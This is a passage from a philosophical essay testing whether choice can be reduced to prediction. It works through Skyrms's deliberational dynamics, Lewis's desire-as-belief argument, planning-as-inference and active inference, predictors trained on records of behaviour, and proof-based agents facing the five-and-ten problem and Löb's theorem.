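When the man's probability falls from 80% to 58%, he might be learning about himself or making up his mind. If he is only learning, choice is part of prediction in Skyrms's model.

Pacuit gives two signs that the Nash map isn't a Bayesian update. First, the map can lower a probability of 100%, which Bayesian updating can't do. If the man starts out certain that he will go to Aleppo, Damascus has a utility of 0.9 and Aleppo 0.1, and one step of the map lowers his probability of going to Aleppo from 100% to 56%. Second, the map treats all acts below the status quo alike, however much they differ in utility.

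A second rule, which Harper calls the Darwin dynamic, looks more like learning:

p′(A) = p(A) · U(A) / U(status quo)

This also takes the man from 80% to 58%. It has the form of Bayes's theorem, with utilities in place of likelihoods, so we could read the man as treating Damascus's higher utility as evidence that he will stay there. The higher utility is evidence of this only if he tends to do what looks better, and we wanted the model to explain whether he does. The size of the shift is also hard to justify as a response to evidence. Adding 10 to every utility changes nothing according to expected utility theory, but the same step then takes him only from 80% to 79%.

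The direction of the shift depends on what the man wants. For a man who wishes to die but has the same beliefs about the book and the same 80% self-prediction, Aleppo has a utility of 0.74, and the Nash map raises his probability of going there to 82%. A defender of the reduction thesis can reply that a person's wishes are evidence about what he will do. That is true, and a friend could use them to forecast where each man will go. But each man's shift is his own response to his wishes, and the friend's forecast of that response could be wrong.

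Harper quotes Skyrms as saying that "it is computation, not perception, that generates the new information". That seems true of the man's beliefs about the book, which he updates because his self-prediction has changed. His self-prediction changed because one city looked better than the other. It therefore seems fair to call the Nash map his decision procedure, at least in problems where it ends in a single act. The defender can welcome the fact that this procedure works entirely on predictions, but it also contains a selection rule, which is to move towards whatever has the higher utility.

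FixDT would treat the man differently. Suppose he goes to Aleppo with whatever probability he predicts, so that every probability is a fixed point. The book will list the right city 90% of the time whichever prediction he adopts, so his expected utility is always 0.1. The Nash map gives the 50% state a value of 0.5 because it holds the book fixed when it compares the cities. Treating predictions as acts therefore leaves open what an agent should suppose when she evaluates them.

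The result can also depend on where deliberation starts. In a game that Harper discusses, player 1 can stop and collect 0.6, or go left or right. If she doesn't stop, player 2 has to guess which way she went, and he wants to be right. Player 1's payoffs are:

| | Player 2 guesses left | Player 2 guesses right |
|---|---|---|
| She goes left | 1 | 0 |
| She goes right | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If each player starts by treating every act as equally likely, going left and going right are each worth 0.5 to player 1, so she shifts towards stopping. Left and right stay equally likely, so player 2 has no reason to favor either one, and player 1 ends up taking the 0.6.

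Harper thinks rational players would do better. If player 2 predicted that player 1 would go right, he would guess right and she would get only 0.2, so going right can't be a sensible plan when she could have stopped. A player 2 who sees that she hasn't stopped should therefore conclude that she went left, and she can collect 1. The step-by-step rule never leads to this outcome from equal starting probabilities. Harper says we would have to reason about the game as classical game theory does, before the dynamics begin, to rule out those starting probabilities.

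## Replacing preferences with predictions of success

FixDT and Skyrms's dynamics both turn acts into predictions but still need utilities to determine which predictions to favour. A more ambitious version of the reduction thesis would turn utilities into predictions too. If wanting something were just believing it would be good, or expecting it to happen, an agent with the right beliefs would need no separate preferences.

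### Wanting rain and believing it good

Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988), set out to refute a simple version of this idea. He was defending the view, which goes back to David Hume, that only desires move us and that beliefs just tell us how to satisfy them. On the opposing view he considered, a rational agent wants something exactly as much as she believes it to be good:

V(A) = C(A°)

V(A) is how much she values A being true, on a scale from 0 to 1. A° is the claim that A is good, and C(A°) is her credence in that claim.

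Lewis's first proof was algebraic. In 1996 he published a simpler one, which Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, sets out in steps. Suppose a gardener doesn't know whether it will rain tomorrow or whether rain would be good, and has these credences:

| | Rain would be good | Rain wouldn't be good |
|---|---|---|
| It rains | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| It stays dry | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Her credence that rain would be good is 0.6, so according to the thesis she wants rain to degree 0.6. The argument then goes as follows:

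1. The thesis must still be true of her if she learns that it will rain. Her credence that rain is good would then be C(A°|A), so that is how much she would value rain.
2. Learning that it will rain doesn't change how much she values rain.
3. So C(A°|A) must always equal C(A°).

In the table, both are 0.6. Suppose a neighbour who knows the garden then tells her that if it stays dry tomorrow, rain would have been good. This rules out the bottom right cell, so she scales up the other three to sum to 1. Her credence that rain would be good rises to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, while her credence that it would be good given that it rains is still 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The thesis now requires her to want rain both to degree 0.75 and to degree 0.6.

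She did nothing wrong in believing her neighbour, so Lewis concluded that we should give up the thesis and keep the ordinary rules for revising beliefs. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, add that it doesn't help to say desire is only roughly equal or proportional to the belief, because the gap can be large and go in either direction.

Some philosophers reject other parts of the argument. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2016) argues that the second step conflicts with the decision theory Lewis assumes. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (Byrne and Hájek, 1997) suggests that Lewis's opponents could adopt a version of causal decision theory, or say that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised agents.

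Price (1989), in *Defending desire-as-belief*, responded with a small change to the formula, as Campbell reports. How much the gardener wants rain should match how likely rain is to be good *supposing that it rains*:

V(A) = C(A°|A)

This is 0.6 both before and after the neighbour's remark, so the contradiction disappears. Lewis answered that the new formula amounts to V(A) = C(G|A), where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. He didn't try to refute this view, but said it wasn't the one he had been attacking, because it implies that rational people with the same evidence and starting credences can't differ in what they want.

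Campbell's defence of the original thesis leads to a similar formula. He argues that if the thesis is true, believing that A is good must be the same as believing that something good will happen given A, so learning can't make the two beliefs differ. He acknowledges Lewis's earlier argument that no claim's probability can always match a conditional probability in this way, but considers it controversial. He also thinks that "something good" can mean different things for different agents, which would let equally informed people want different things.

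This last point saves the formula but weakens the reduction thesis. If two gardeners agree about everything that will happen, but one wants rain and the other doesn't because each has a different G, then the choice of G plays the role that utilities used to play. If there is only one G, wanting is a kind of prediction, but we can't work out what G is from the weather and the state of the seedlings alone.

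Hájek and Pettit try to avoid Lewis's conclusion by appealing to the meaning of "good". Lewis assumed that "rain would be good" makes the same claim throughout the argument. But if calling something good just means that one approves of it, the claim depends on the speaker's state of mind. When the neighbour's remark changes the gardener's credences, A° may become a different claim, and her credence in the new claim may still match her desire.

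Lewis anticipated this and thought it was too easy. If we can pick a new claim each time, someone who wants rain to degree 0.6 needs only to believe *something* to degree 0.6. Hájek and Pettit reply that well-established ethical theories can determine the claim. Many consequentialists, for example, think that the right option is the one that maximises expected goodness by the agent's own credences, so what "right" refers to changes as she learns. This seems a good answer to Lewis, but it doesn't much help a defender of the reduction thesis. If "rain would be good" means "I approve of rain", believing it is a way of reporting a preference, and the gardener must already have that preference.

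Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes that a rational person wants things to the extent of their *expected* goodness, a thesis both sides can accept. This is consistent with decision theory, but only because it is the expected utility formula with "goodness" in place of "utility". It doesn't specify what makes one outcome better than another.

### Assuming success

Price's formula has a counterpart in engineering. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews a family of methods that treat deciding as "simply an inference problem". They add an imaginary event, which we can call success, to a model of the world. The probability of success depends on the reward r:

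P(success) = exp(r)

We can keep the probability of success from exceeding 1 by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward. The agent then assumes that it has succeeded and works out which act probably led to that success. It needs no step for choosing the highest value, and any method for inferring from evidence can be used for planning.

This works well when each act has a definite result, because better acts are more probable given success, but it runs into trouble when results depend on chance. Suppose an agent can take a sure payoff of 5 or a gamble with a 10% chance of 10 and a 90% chance of 0, and that both acts are equally likely before it assumes success. The gamble's weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁰ ≈ 2,204.

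| | Sure payoff | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 5 | 1 |
| Weight for success | e⁵ ≈ 148 | ≈ 2,204 |
| Probability of the act, given success | 6% | 94% |

The agent almost always gambles, although the sure payoff has five times the expected utility. Assuming success also changes the agent's beliefs about the gamble. Given that it gambled and succeeded, the probability that the gamble paid 10 is over 99.9%, so the method treats a win as nearly certain when the agent has no reason to expect one. Levine describes this as the agent assuming that it can influence chance events as well as its own acts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also warns that exact inference in such a model produces risk-seeking policies when outcomes depend on chance.

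The exponential matters here. If the probability of success were just a tenth of the payoff, it would be 0.5 for the sure payoff and 0.1 for the gamble. Assuming success would then make the sure payoff 83% likely, and ranking acts by probability of success would give the same order as ranking them by expected utility. Engineers use the exponential because it turns sums into products, and rewards add over many steps while probabilities multiply.

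The inference also depends on equal starting odds. If the agent took the sure payoff 99% of the time out of habit, assuming success would raise the probability of the gamble only to 13%. Expected utility theory doesn't use the probability that the agent will perform an act, as Spohn emphasised, but an inference from success depends on it.

Levine's correction holds the world's probabilities fixed. The agent may adjust the probabilities of its acts to fit success, but it has to keep a 10% chance of winning the gamble. The probability of each act is then proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, e⁵ for the sure payoff and e¹ for the gamble, so the sure payoff gets 98.2%. The gamble gets the other 1.8% because the corrected method maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads probability over its acts. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number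 makes the entropy matter less, and the probability of the better act approaches 100%.

Holding the chances fixed removes the bad advice, but it requires treating acts and outcomes differently. Ordinary inference would update the probabilities of everything connected with success, while the corrected version updates only those of things that are up to the agent. Somebody therefore has to specify in advance which variables the agent controls.

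### Which inference is planning?

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, point out that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations:

- Marginal inference adds up the weights of all the combinations of acts and outcomes.
- Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single combination with the highest weight.
- Marginal MAP inference finds the best fixed sequence of acts, adding up over the outcomes.

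They argue that planning is a fourth kind. It finds the best policy, in which each act can depend on what has happened so far. Marginal MAP is right if the commuter has to decide tonight whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow. But if she can look out of the window in the morning first, it undervalues her prospects because it doesn't account for her ability to react.

All four calculations maximise the same quantity plus an entropy term, and only the entropy term differs. With x for states and a for acts, marginal inference and planning use these terms at each step:

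- Marginal inference: H(x_{t+1}, a_t | x_t)
- Planning: H(x_{t+1} | a_t, x_t)

Marginal inference and planning differ by H(a_t | x_t), the agent's uncertainty about its own action. Marginal inference rewards this uncertainty but planning doesn't, so planning can put all the probability on the best policy. In a deterministic environment, MAP, marginal MAP and planning give the same result.

To test this, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues generated 5,000 small artificial decision problems with varying amounts of randomness. In the most random ones, their approximate version of planning inference chose better actions than exact versions of the other kinds of inference. In the least random ones, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better than the approximation. They also built an environment where an agent could give up some reward to reduce its need to react to events. Their method stayed free to react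 and earned a reward of 1, while a method based on marginal MAP gave up reward to avoid situations it couldn't plan for and earned 0.33.

Their method doesn't remove the preference for lucky gambles by itself. It scores the best policy π by

(1/λ) · max_π log E[exp(λR)]

where R is the total reward and λ sets how much the agent seeks risk. With λ = 1, the gamble scores 7.7 and the sure payoff scores 5, so the agent gambles. As λ approaches zero, the scores approach the expected rewards of 1 and 5. The agent changes its mind when λ is about 0.44. Multiplying every reward by 0.4 would therefore change its act even with λ = 1, although for von Neumann and Morgenstern the unit of utility is arbitrary.

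According to *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk et al., 2026), removing uncertainty about acts turns inference into maximising expected reward. In the gambling example, this seems true only if we also hold the world's chances fixed, as Levine does.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues make a good case that planning belongs to the same mathematical family as other kinds of inference. But their definition of planning as inference contains a "max", which is why it yields the best policy. The selection rule is now part of the inference problem that the agent solves with its model.

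### Preferences as expectations

Active inference, the theory behind Demski's biased motor, comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues. In it, preferences themselves take the form of probabilities. An agent that prefers one outcome to another gives it a higher prior probability, as if it expected to get what it likes. Nuijten and colleagues connect this to rewards with the formula

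p̂(o) ∝ exp(R(o))

where p̂ is the preference distribution and R(o) is the reward for outcome o.

The agent then looks for acts with a low expected free energy. In one common form, this is

G(a) = KL(q(o|a) ‖ p̂(o)) + E[H(o|s, θ)] − I(o; θ|s)

Here q is what the agent predicts, s is the state of the world, and θ stands for lasting features of the world that the agent is unsure about.

The first term, *risk*, measures how far the outcomes the agent predicts for an act differ from those it prefers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they become more different. The risk is 5.0 for the sure payoff of 5 and 8.7 for the gamble, so this term favours the sure payoff.

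The second term, *ambiguity*, is how uncertain the agent would be about its observations even if it knew the state of the world. If the commuter checks the weather through frosted glass, the same sky could look several different ways, and opening the window reduces this ambiguity.

The last term, *novelty*, is how much the agent expects to learn about θ. It counts in favour of an act, so the formula subtracts it. If the commuter doesn't know whether her umbrella leaks, holding it under the shower has novelty.

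The risk term isn't just expected utility with the sign changed. It works out as

risk = −(expected reward) − (entropy of the predicted outcomes) + a constant

so it also favours acts with varied results. Suppose someone's preference distribution gives tea 80% and coffee 20%. One machine always serves tea, and a faulty one serves tea 80% of the time and coffee otherwise. The faulty machine matches her preferences perfectly and has a risk of 0, while the reliable one has a risk of 0.22. Someone maximising expected utility would use the reliable machine, because she likes tea better. A defender could sharpen the distribution to give tea 99.9%, but a number that we can adjust to get the right choice looks more like a measure of how much she wants tea than like a forecast.

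### Beliefs that evidence can't change

On this theory, a hungry traveller in a desert who wants to eat assigns a high prior probability to eating. If that were an ordinary belief, several days without food would lead her to revise it, and she would stop wanting food. Since she gets hungrier instead, critics object that her "belief" is really a desire.

The objection grew out of an older puzzle. If animals try only to avoid surprise, they should sit in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. The usual answer is that animals expect food and light, so they would find the room surprising. The philosopher Colin Klein, in *What do predictive coders want?* (2018), argues that solutions of this kind either don't fit the evidence or require impossibly difficult computations. The psychologists Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*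 (2020), also doubt that predictions can replace desires.

Nuijten and colleagues build their agents in a way that supports the critics. Each agent has a model of how the world works and a separate preference distribution. Real observations update its beliefs about the world but not its preferences. In the desert, such an agent would have two probabilities for eating tonight, a low one from its model and a high one from its preferences. The formula needs both because its risk term compares them.

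One defence is that some priors are so confident that evidence hardly changes them. Evolution might have given animals such a prior about being fed. But the traveller can also predict quite accurately that she won't eat tonight, and she needs this prediction to see that she should keep walking. A single very confident belief couldn't be both the expectation that she will be fed and the prediction that she won't.

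Other defenders accept most of the objection. In *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (2022), Ryan Smith, Maxwell Ramstead and Alex Kiefer argue that the mathematics of active inference contains terms we can identify with what an agent desires and how strongly. They think the theory is still useful because it puts the drives for information and reward into one formula. This is a sensible defense of active inference, but writing a preference as a probability doesn't make it a prediction, so the defense gives up the claim that preferences are predictions, which would have supported the reduction thesis.

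### The same acts from different beliefs

We can't settle the matter by watching what agents do, and a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s helps to explain why. *Complete Class*, a LessWrong post, sets out a version of the theorem for finitely many worlds and acts.

Suppose there are two possible worlds and three acts, with these utilities:

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
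| Safe | 2 | 2 |
| Left | 10 | 1 |
| Right | 1 | 10 |

A coin toss between left and right beats "safe" in both worlds, with an expected utility of 5.5 in each, although no single act in the table does. A coin toss beat the farmer's beans in much the same way. An act or mixture of acts is *admissible* if no alternative is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. According to the theorem, a choice is admissible exactly when it maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities that gives every world a positive chance. To find the probabilities, we can plot the utilities of each act and mixture as a point, then draw a line that touches the resulting shape at the agent's choice, with everything better on the other side from the shape. The slope of the line gives the probabilities.

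So if an agent makes admissible choices, we can always describe it as having beliefs about which world it is in. *Complete Class* also gives a second reading of the same proof, and the mathematics doesn't favour either one. If we treat the two worlds as two people and each column as one person's preferences, the theorem shows that any efficient compromise maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. The same slope now represents how much each person counts, and probabilities are not involved.

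Probabilities and utilities can also change places within one person's decision. Expected utility depends only on each state's probability multiplied by the utility of the act in that state. If we raise a state's probability and reduce the utilities there in proportion, the product stays the same. For example, the commuter gave rain a probability of 0.3. We could instead describe her as giving it 0.5 and caring about outcomes differently depending on the weather:

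| | Rain (0.5) | Dry (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 4.2 | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 14 | 7.0 |

The expected utilities are the same as before, and describing any other act in this way would also leave its expected utility unchanged. Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities only because it assumes that an outcome is worth the same in every state to the person choosing, and we can't tell from her choices alone whether that is true.

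Watching her respond to evidence wouldn't help either. Suppose a forecast of rain is twice as likely on days when it rains as on dry days. In both descriptions, the forecast leads her to double the weight on rain relative to dry weather, and she then prefers the umbrella by 9.8 to 7.0 (before we rescale the weights to add up to 1). An observer can see that part of what determines her choice responds to forecasts and part doesn't, but the part that doesn't could be a prior, a utility or a mixture of the two.

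Lewis's thesis has a related problem. In the decision theory he used, more than one pair of credences and values can represent the same preferences. Hájek and Pettit note that even if desire equals belief in one representation of an agent, it won't in some equally good ones.

Given this result, behaviour can neither refute nor support the reduction thesis. When an active inference agent finds its way out of a maze, that isn't evidence that it has expectations in place of preferences, because an agent with ordinary beliefs and desires could make the same moves. To choose between the descriptions, we would need to look at how the agent works, or decide whether it makes sense to call one of its numbers false, as we can call a forecast of rain false but not a desire for rain.

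### Predictors that choose

Engineers have also trained predictors on records of behaviour and then used them to choose actions. Two early studies found failures that follow from the arguments above.

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, examined predictors that mistake their own acts for evidence. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right box. A predictor trained on the expert's record learns that the chosen box always contains the prize. When the predictor has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random. It then becomes certain that the prize is in that box, and is wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this mistake a delusion. Their remedy is to treat the predictor's acts as interventions, so that it learns from what it observes without counting its own acts as evidence.

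The other failure is the lucky gamble again. The Decision Transformer learns to predict the next act in a record from the total reward that followed. To use it, a person asks for a high reward and takes the act it predicts. Suppose the records contain the sure payoff and the gamble equally often. Everyone who got 10 had gambled, so a perfect predictor asked for 10 will always predict the gamble, and the user will get 1 on average. If the user asks for 5, it will predict the sure payoff, and the user will get 5. The user can't tell just from the rewards in the records which request is realistic.

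*You Can't Count on Luck* (Keiran Paster, Sheila McIlraith and Jimmy Ba, 2022) showed that predictors of this kind can fail badly when outcomes depend on chance. Its alternative method groups similar records and labels each group with its *average* reward. In the example, the gambles would get the label 1 and the sure payoffs the label 5, so asking for the highest label leads to the better act. In tests on games including Connect Four against a partly random opponent and the number puzzle 2048, the rewards the method achieved matched the requested ones much more closely. But averaging the rewards and asking for the highest average is expected utility maximisation using a predictor.

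Recent work on inference-based planners has focused on which corrections they need. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) restates Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues' entropy term in terms of active inference. Nuijten and colleagues then tested several combinations of corrections in three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes in each. These planners use models that the researchers wrote by hand, so the tests don't show whether predictors trained on records would do as well.

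In Frozen Lake, the agent has to avoid holes it can detect only through noisy sensors, but it can switch to a mode that makes the readings almost certain. In RockSample, it can visit three rocks that may be good or bad, check them from a distance, or leave for a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, it has to find gold while avoiding pits and a monster, and it can scan to make its observations more accurate for one step.

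| Planner | Frozen Lake (success) | RockSample (average reward) | Wumpus World (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with no correction | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning correction only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Planning correction and risk term | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier active inference method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Full expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

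The planning correction alone made little difference. Most of the improvement came from the terms that reward gathering information. In RockSample, every planner without the novelty term walked straight to the exit, while the full version checked the rocks and collected 98.7% of the good ones.

This is good evidence that novelty helps planners of this kind, but not that preferences are really expectations, because the researchers gave every planner its preferences and changed only how it used them. The results also don't show that expected utility is the wrong standard. These agents hold their beliefs about the rocks fixed while planning, so without the novelty term they can't take into account that a good reading would make a rock worth sampling. If an agent maximised expected utility and could foresee what it would learn, it would also have a reason to check the rocks, because checking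 can help it avoid the penalty for sampling a bad one.

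## Agents that deduce their own action from axioms

Planners that treat choice as inference use probabilities, and an engineer has to tell them which variables they control. A more literal version of the reduction thesis does without both and treats choice as deduction followed by a comparison of numbers. An agent could start from world axioms that completely describe its situation and its own workings, prove what follows from each act, and take the act with the best proven result.

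### A program that proves what it could do

*What a reduction of “could” could look like*, a LessWrong post by Vladimir Slepnev, who writes there as cousin_it, describes such an agent. The world is a program that runs the agent as one of its parts and outputs a utility. The agent is a program that outputs an act. Both are deterministic, and the agent has the full code of both. It works like this:

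1. It searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if the agent outputs act A, the world outputs utility U".
2. When the search ends, it picks out the theorem with the highest U.
3. It outputs the act in that theorem.

In Newcomb's problem, the world program runs the agent once to decide whether to fill the opaque box, and again to determine which boxes it takes. The agent can easily prove that it gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both, so it takes one. It deduces from the code, without being told, that the prediction depends on its output. In simple worlds, proving what follows from each action is therefore a way to carry out the supposition that functional decision theory calls for.

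This exposes the agent to Schwarz's objection that supposing a different output involves a contradiction. Logicians count "if P, then Q" as true whenever P is false. So if the agent takes one box, "if it takes both, it gets a billion dollars" is true, and so is the theorem about $1,000. It's unclear why the agent wouldn't prove the billion-dollar sentence and take both boxes.

Slepnev answers that if the agent proved that taking both boxes yields a billion dollars, it would take both boxes, since a billion is the highest utility on offer. The proof would then imply that it gets a billion, but the code shows that it would get $1,000. So if the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof for the agent to find. The agent also can't prove that it won't take both boxes, because it could then prove the billion-dollar claim in a few more steps.

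We can see from outside that the agent will take one box. To prove this itself, the agent would have to prove that its search won't find a better theorem, which amounts to proving that its axioms are consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency. The agent therefore compares both options without discovering that one of them is impossible. Slepnev uses this to explain what it means to say that a deterministic agent "could" do something.

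One reader pointed out that an agent's proof about an act it doesn't take doesn't show what *would* have happened. If the agent proves that one act yields 5 and another yields 1,000, it takes the second and gets 1,000. The theorem about the 5 helped it choose, but nothing shows that the agent would really have got 5 from the first act.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an idealised version with no limit on proof length. The algorithm goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and stops at the first one it can prove some option leads to. When it evaluates its own options, it reliably finds the best provable result, for the same reason that Slepnev's agent does.

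The algorithm can fail when it evaluates the options of something other than itself. Suppose a device always outputs "low", and that high, medium and low are worth 3, 2 and 1. The device's code implies that it doesn't output "medium", so "if it outputs medium, the result is 3" can be proved. The algorithm may then recommend medium, although high is better. So a complete description and valid deductions aren't enough to identify the best option. The algorithm works only when the act depends on the deduction. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "low" written on it should count as an agent.

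They also describe a game of Slepnev's in which better prediction leads to a worse result. A human and the algorithm each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human knows that the algorithm can predict her, so she writes 9. The algorithm proves that she will write 9, so it writes 1.

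### Five dollars or ten

A small change to the agent causes a stranger failure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. It knows its own code and the code of its world, which pays out the value of the bill it takes. The agent looks for proofs of sentences that state a payoff for each bill. If it proves one in which the $5 bill pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

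Let S be the sentence "If I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0." S looks false, so one would expect the agent to find no proof of it. But suppose that it did:

1. It would take the $5, because S makes the $5 look better.
2. It would get $5, so the first half of S would be true.
3. It wouldn't take the $10, so the second half would be true as well, as a conditional with a false antecedent.

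So S is true if the agent can find a proof of it, and the agent can establish this by examining its own code. By Löb's theorem (1955), a system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. The agent therefore proves S and takes the $5.

The theorem is surprising because we might expect a sensible reasoner to accept "if I can prove it, it's true" about everything. Löb showed that a system can prove this only about sentences that it can prove anyway. The argument uses a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then S is true". (Arithmetic allows sentences that refer to themselves in this way.)

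1. If the system can prove L, it can also prove that L is provable, and the two together give it S. So if L is provable, S is provable.
2. The system can follow this reasoning, and it has already proved that if S is provable, S is true. So it can prove that if L is provable, S is true.
3. But that is just what L amounts to, so the system has proved L.
4. It can therefore prove that L is provable, and S follows.

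*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that this problem affects far more than proof-searching programs. Most models of agency in philosophy, game theory and computer science use one of a few standard logics of knowledge or belief, which become inconsistent when we add self-referring sentences. The paper proposes two replacement logics that stay consistent.

Löb's theorem also applies to an agent that decides literally by predicting its own act. Suppose the agent's rule is to do X whenever it finds a proof that it will do X. Then if "I will do X" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, "I will do X" is therefore provable, so the agent does X. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) points out that this argument works for any act. The agent's prediction is correct, but how good X is has no effect on what the agent does.

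S isn't a false prediction either, since the agent takes the $5, gets $5, and observes nothing that conflicts with what it proved. A commenter on Slepnev's post gave a version with probabilities. Act 1 yields 1,000 and act 2 yields 5, but the agent relies on a module that assigns 99% probability to "if act 1, then 1, and if act 2, then 5". The agent takes act 2, which makes both conditionals true, so scoring the module on how much probability it gives to false statements wouldn't reveal the problem. Slepnev responded that a module can be completely truthful and still be "evil".

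The five-and-ten problem is a serious difficulty for the reduction thesis. The agent has true axioms, reasons validly from them, values money correctly and follows a rule that sounds reasonable, but it still takes the $5 instead of the $10. It needed to know what would happen if it took the $10, and a true material conditional doesn't provide that information.

### Search order and proof length

The five-and-ten agent takes the $10 by default, but takes the $5 if it proves any theorem that favours the $5. A proof of S therefore makes it take the $5, whatever order it searches in, provided it searches long enough to find the proof. If it stops too early, it finds no such theorem and takes the $10.

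Slepnev's agent isn't vulnerable in this way because it finishes its search before choosing the action with the highest utility in any theorem it has found. It needs enough time to find the real proof that taking the $10 yields $10. If it has that proof, and its axioms are consistent, it can't also have proved that taking the $10 yields nothing.

A third design starts with the shortest proofs and acts on the first comparison it finds. It takes the $10 here, since the true results are easy to read off the code. But cousin_it (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, notes that shorter proofs aren't always safer. Suppose the world program runs a long calculation before it pays out the $10. A real proof about the $10 has to follow the calculation, but a spurious one can skip it by relying on the agent not taking the $10, so it could easily be shorter. If the calculation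 ended in a payout of nothing, the agent might still take the right bill, but because of a spurious proof.

In the post's more contrived worked example, an agent checks a proof from a separate search program and acts on it if it is valid. The search program looks only for a proof that the worse act is best and, by Löb's theorem, finds a valid one.

It is harder to show that an agent with an impartial search would make the same mistake. Löb's theorem applies only if a proof of S would determine what the agent does, and an agent that acts on the first proof it finds might find a different one first. A commenter tried several times to design a world that gets around this, but cousin_it questioned steps in each attempt. *Embedded Agency* makes the stronger claim that the shortest proof will be spurious when a world is hard enough to predict.

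### A third axiom

The selection rule is part of the code of all these agents. A reader of *What a reduction of “could” could look like* tried to make it an axiom instead, so that the act itself would be a theorem. The reader's axioms were roughly these:

- The agent does act 1 or act 2.
- Either it does act 1 and gets 1,000, or it does act 2 and gets 1,000,000.
- If doing one act implies a higher utility than doing another implies, the agent doesn't do the other.

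The last of these is meant to express "I maximise utility". The axioms entail that act 1 implies 1,000 and act 2 implies 1,000,000, so the agent doesn't do act 1 and therefore does act 2. This fits the reduction thesis exactly, since the choice is the last line of a proof.

Another participant showed that the axioms are inconsistent. The axioms imply that the agent does act 2, so it doesn't do act 1. "If the agent does act 1, it gets 1,000,000,000" is then true, because its antecedent is false. A billion is more than a million, so by the maximising axiom the agent doesn't do act 2.

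The participant concluded that the theory an agent uses to find arguments must not include the rules about which arguments lead to which acts. An agent may know that it maximises utility, but it can't use this knowledge while working out how the outcome depends on its act. The participant also objected to the axiom that gives the results of the two acts, because finding those results is most of what deciding involves. The reader replied that the axiom could stand for the stored conclusion of a longer argument, which seems fair.

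The reader then tried axioms about all possible agents: any agent that takes one box receives 1,000,000, any agent that takes both receives 1,000, and the right decision is by definition whatever the best-off agent decides. These axioms don't seem to lead to a contradiction, but the definition now contains an instruction to find the maximum payoff, and the axioms no longer describe what this particular agent will do.

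If the participant is right that the rule has to stay outside the theory, the agent needs a decision procedure separate from its deductions. But the contradiction comes partly from how the reader worded the axiom. With the logician's "if", the maximising axiom is false of every agent that has a choice, because some true conditional always gives a higher payoff for an act the agent doesn't do. A better axiom would be that the agent does whatever has the best *proven* result. Slepnev's agent already has something like this among its premises, because it knows its own code. No contradiction follows, since the agent can't rule out that its search will find a proof of a better result.

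So the theory can include a description of the rule, as long as the agent can't use it to deduce its action too early. Keeping the rule in the code isn't enough to make an agent safe. The five-and-ten agent's rule is also in its code, and the agent takes the $5 because that rule lets it infer its action from a single proof.

The exchange supports the more limited conclusion that Slepnev's agent reaches the best proven result without proving that it will. The agent compares theorems and outputs an act, but it couldn't have proved beforehand that it would output that act. Anyone who says that "take the largest" was a fixed axiom all along must therefore mean an instruction that the agent carries out, not a premise from which it deduces its act.

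### Leaving a blank for oneself

In another LessWrong discussion, participants used "naive decision theory" to mean a program that assumes each of its possible outputs in turn, deduces what would follow and picks the best. A critic said that applied mathematicians don't do this. Their programs use a variable, say *a*, for their own output. If such a program finds its own code elsewhere in the problem, it writes *a* there too. It then calculates the payoff for each value of *a* and outputs the best one.

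With the two bills, the payoff is 5 when *a* is 5 and 10 when *a* is 10, so the program takes the $10. It never examines its own code or assumes that it maximises anything, so it cannot prove S. A commenter on cousin_it's post proposed the same approach and noted that it also works for Newcomb's problem.

The critic blamed the trouble on imagining unlimited computing power, but the original example used a search with a maximum length, so that part of the objection fails. The rest of the objection is more persuasive. The person who presented naive decision theory agreed that substituting a symbol is a good way to avoid spurious proofs, but replied that a program that does so is no longer following naive decision theory, but something in the same family as causal decision theory. The critic thought they were only arguing about definitions.

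The agent's action can depend on which occurrences of its own code it replaces with *a*. In Newcomb's problem, that code appears in the part of the world program that fills the opaque box and in the part that hands over the boxes. If the agent replaces only the second occurrence, it reasons like a causal decision theorist and takes both boxes. If it replaces both occurrences, it takes only the opaque box, as functional decision theory recommends.

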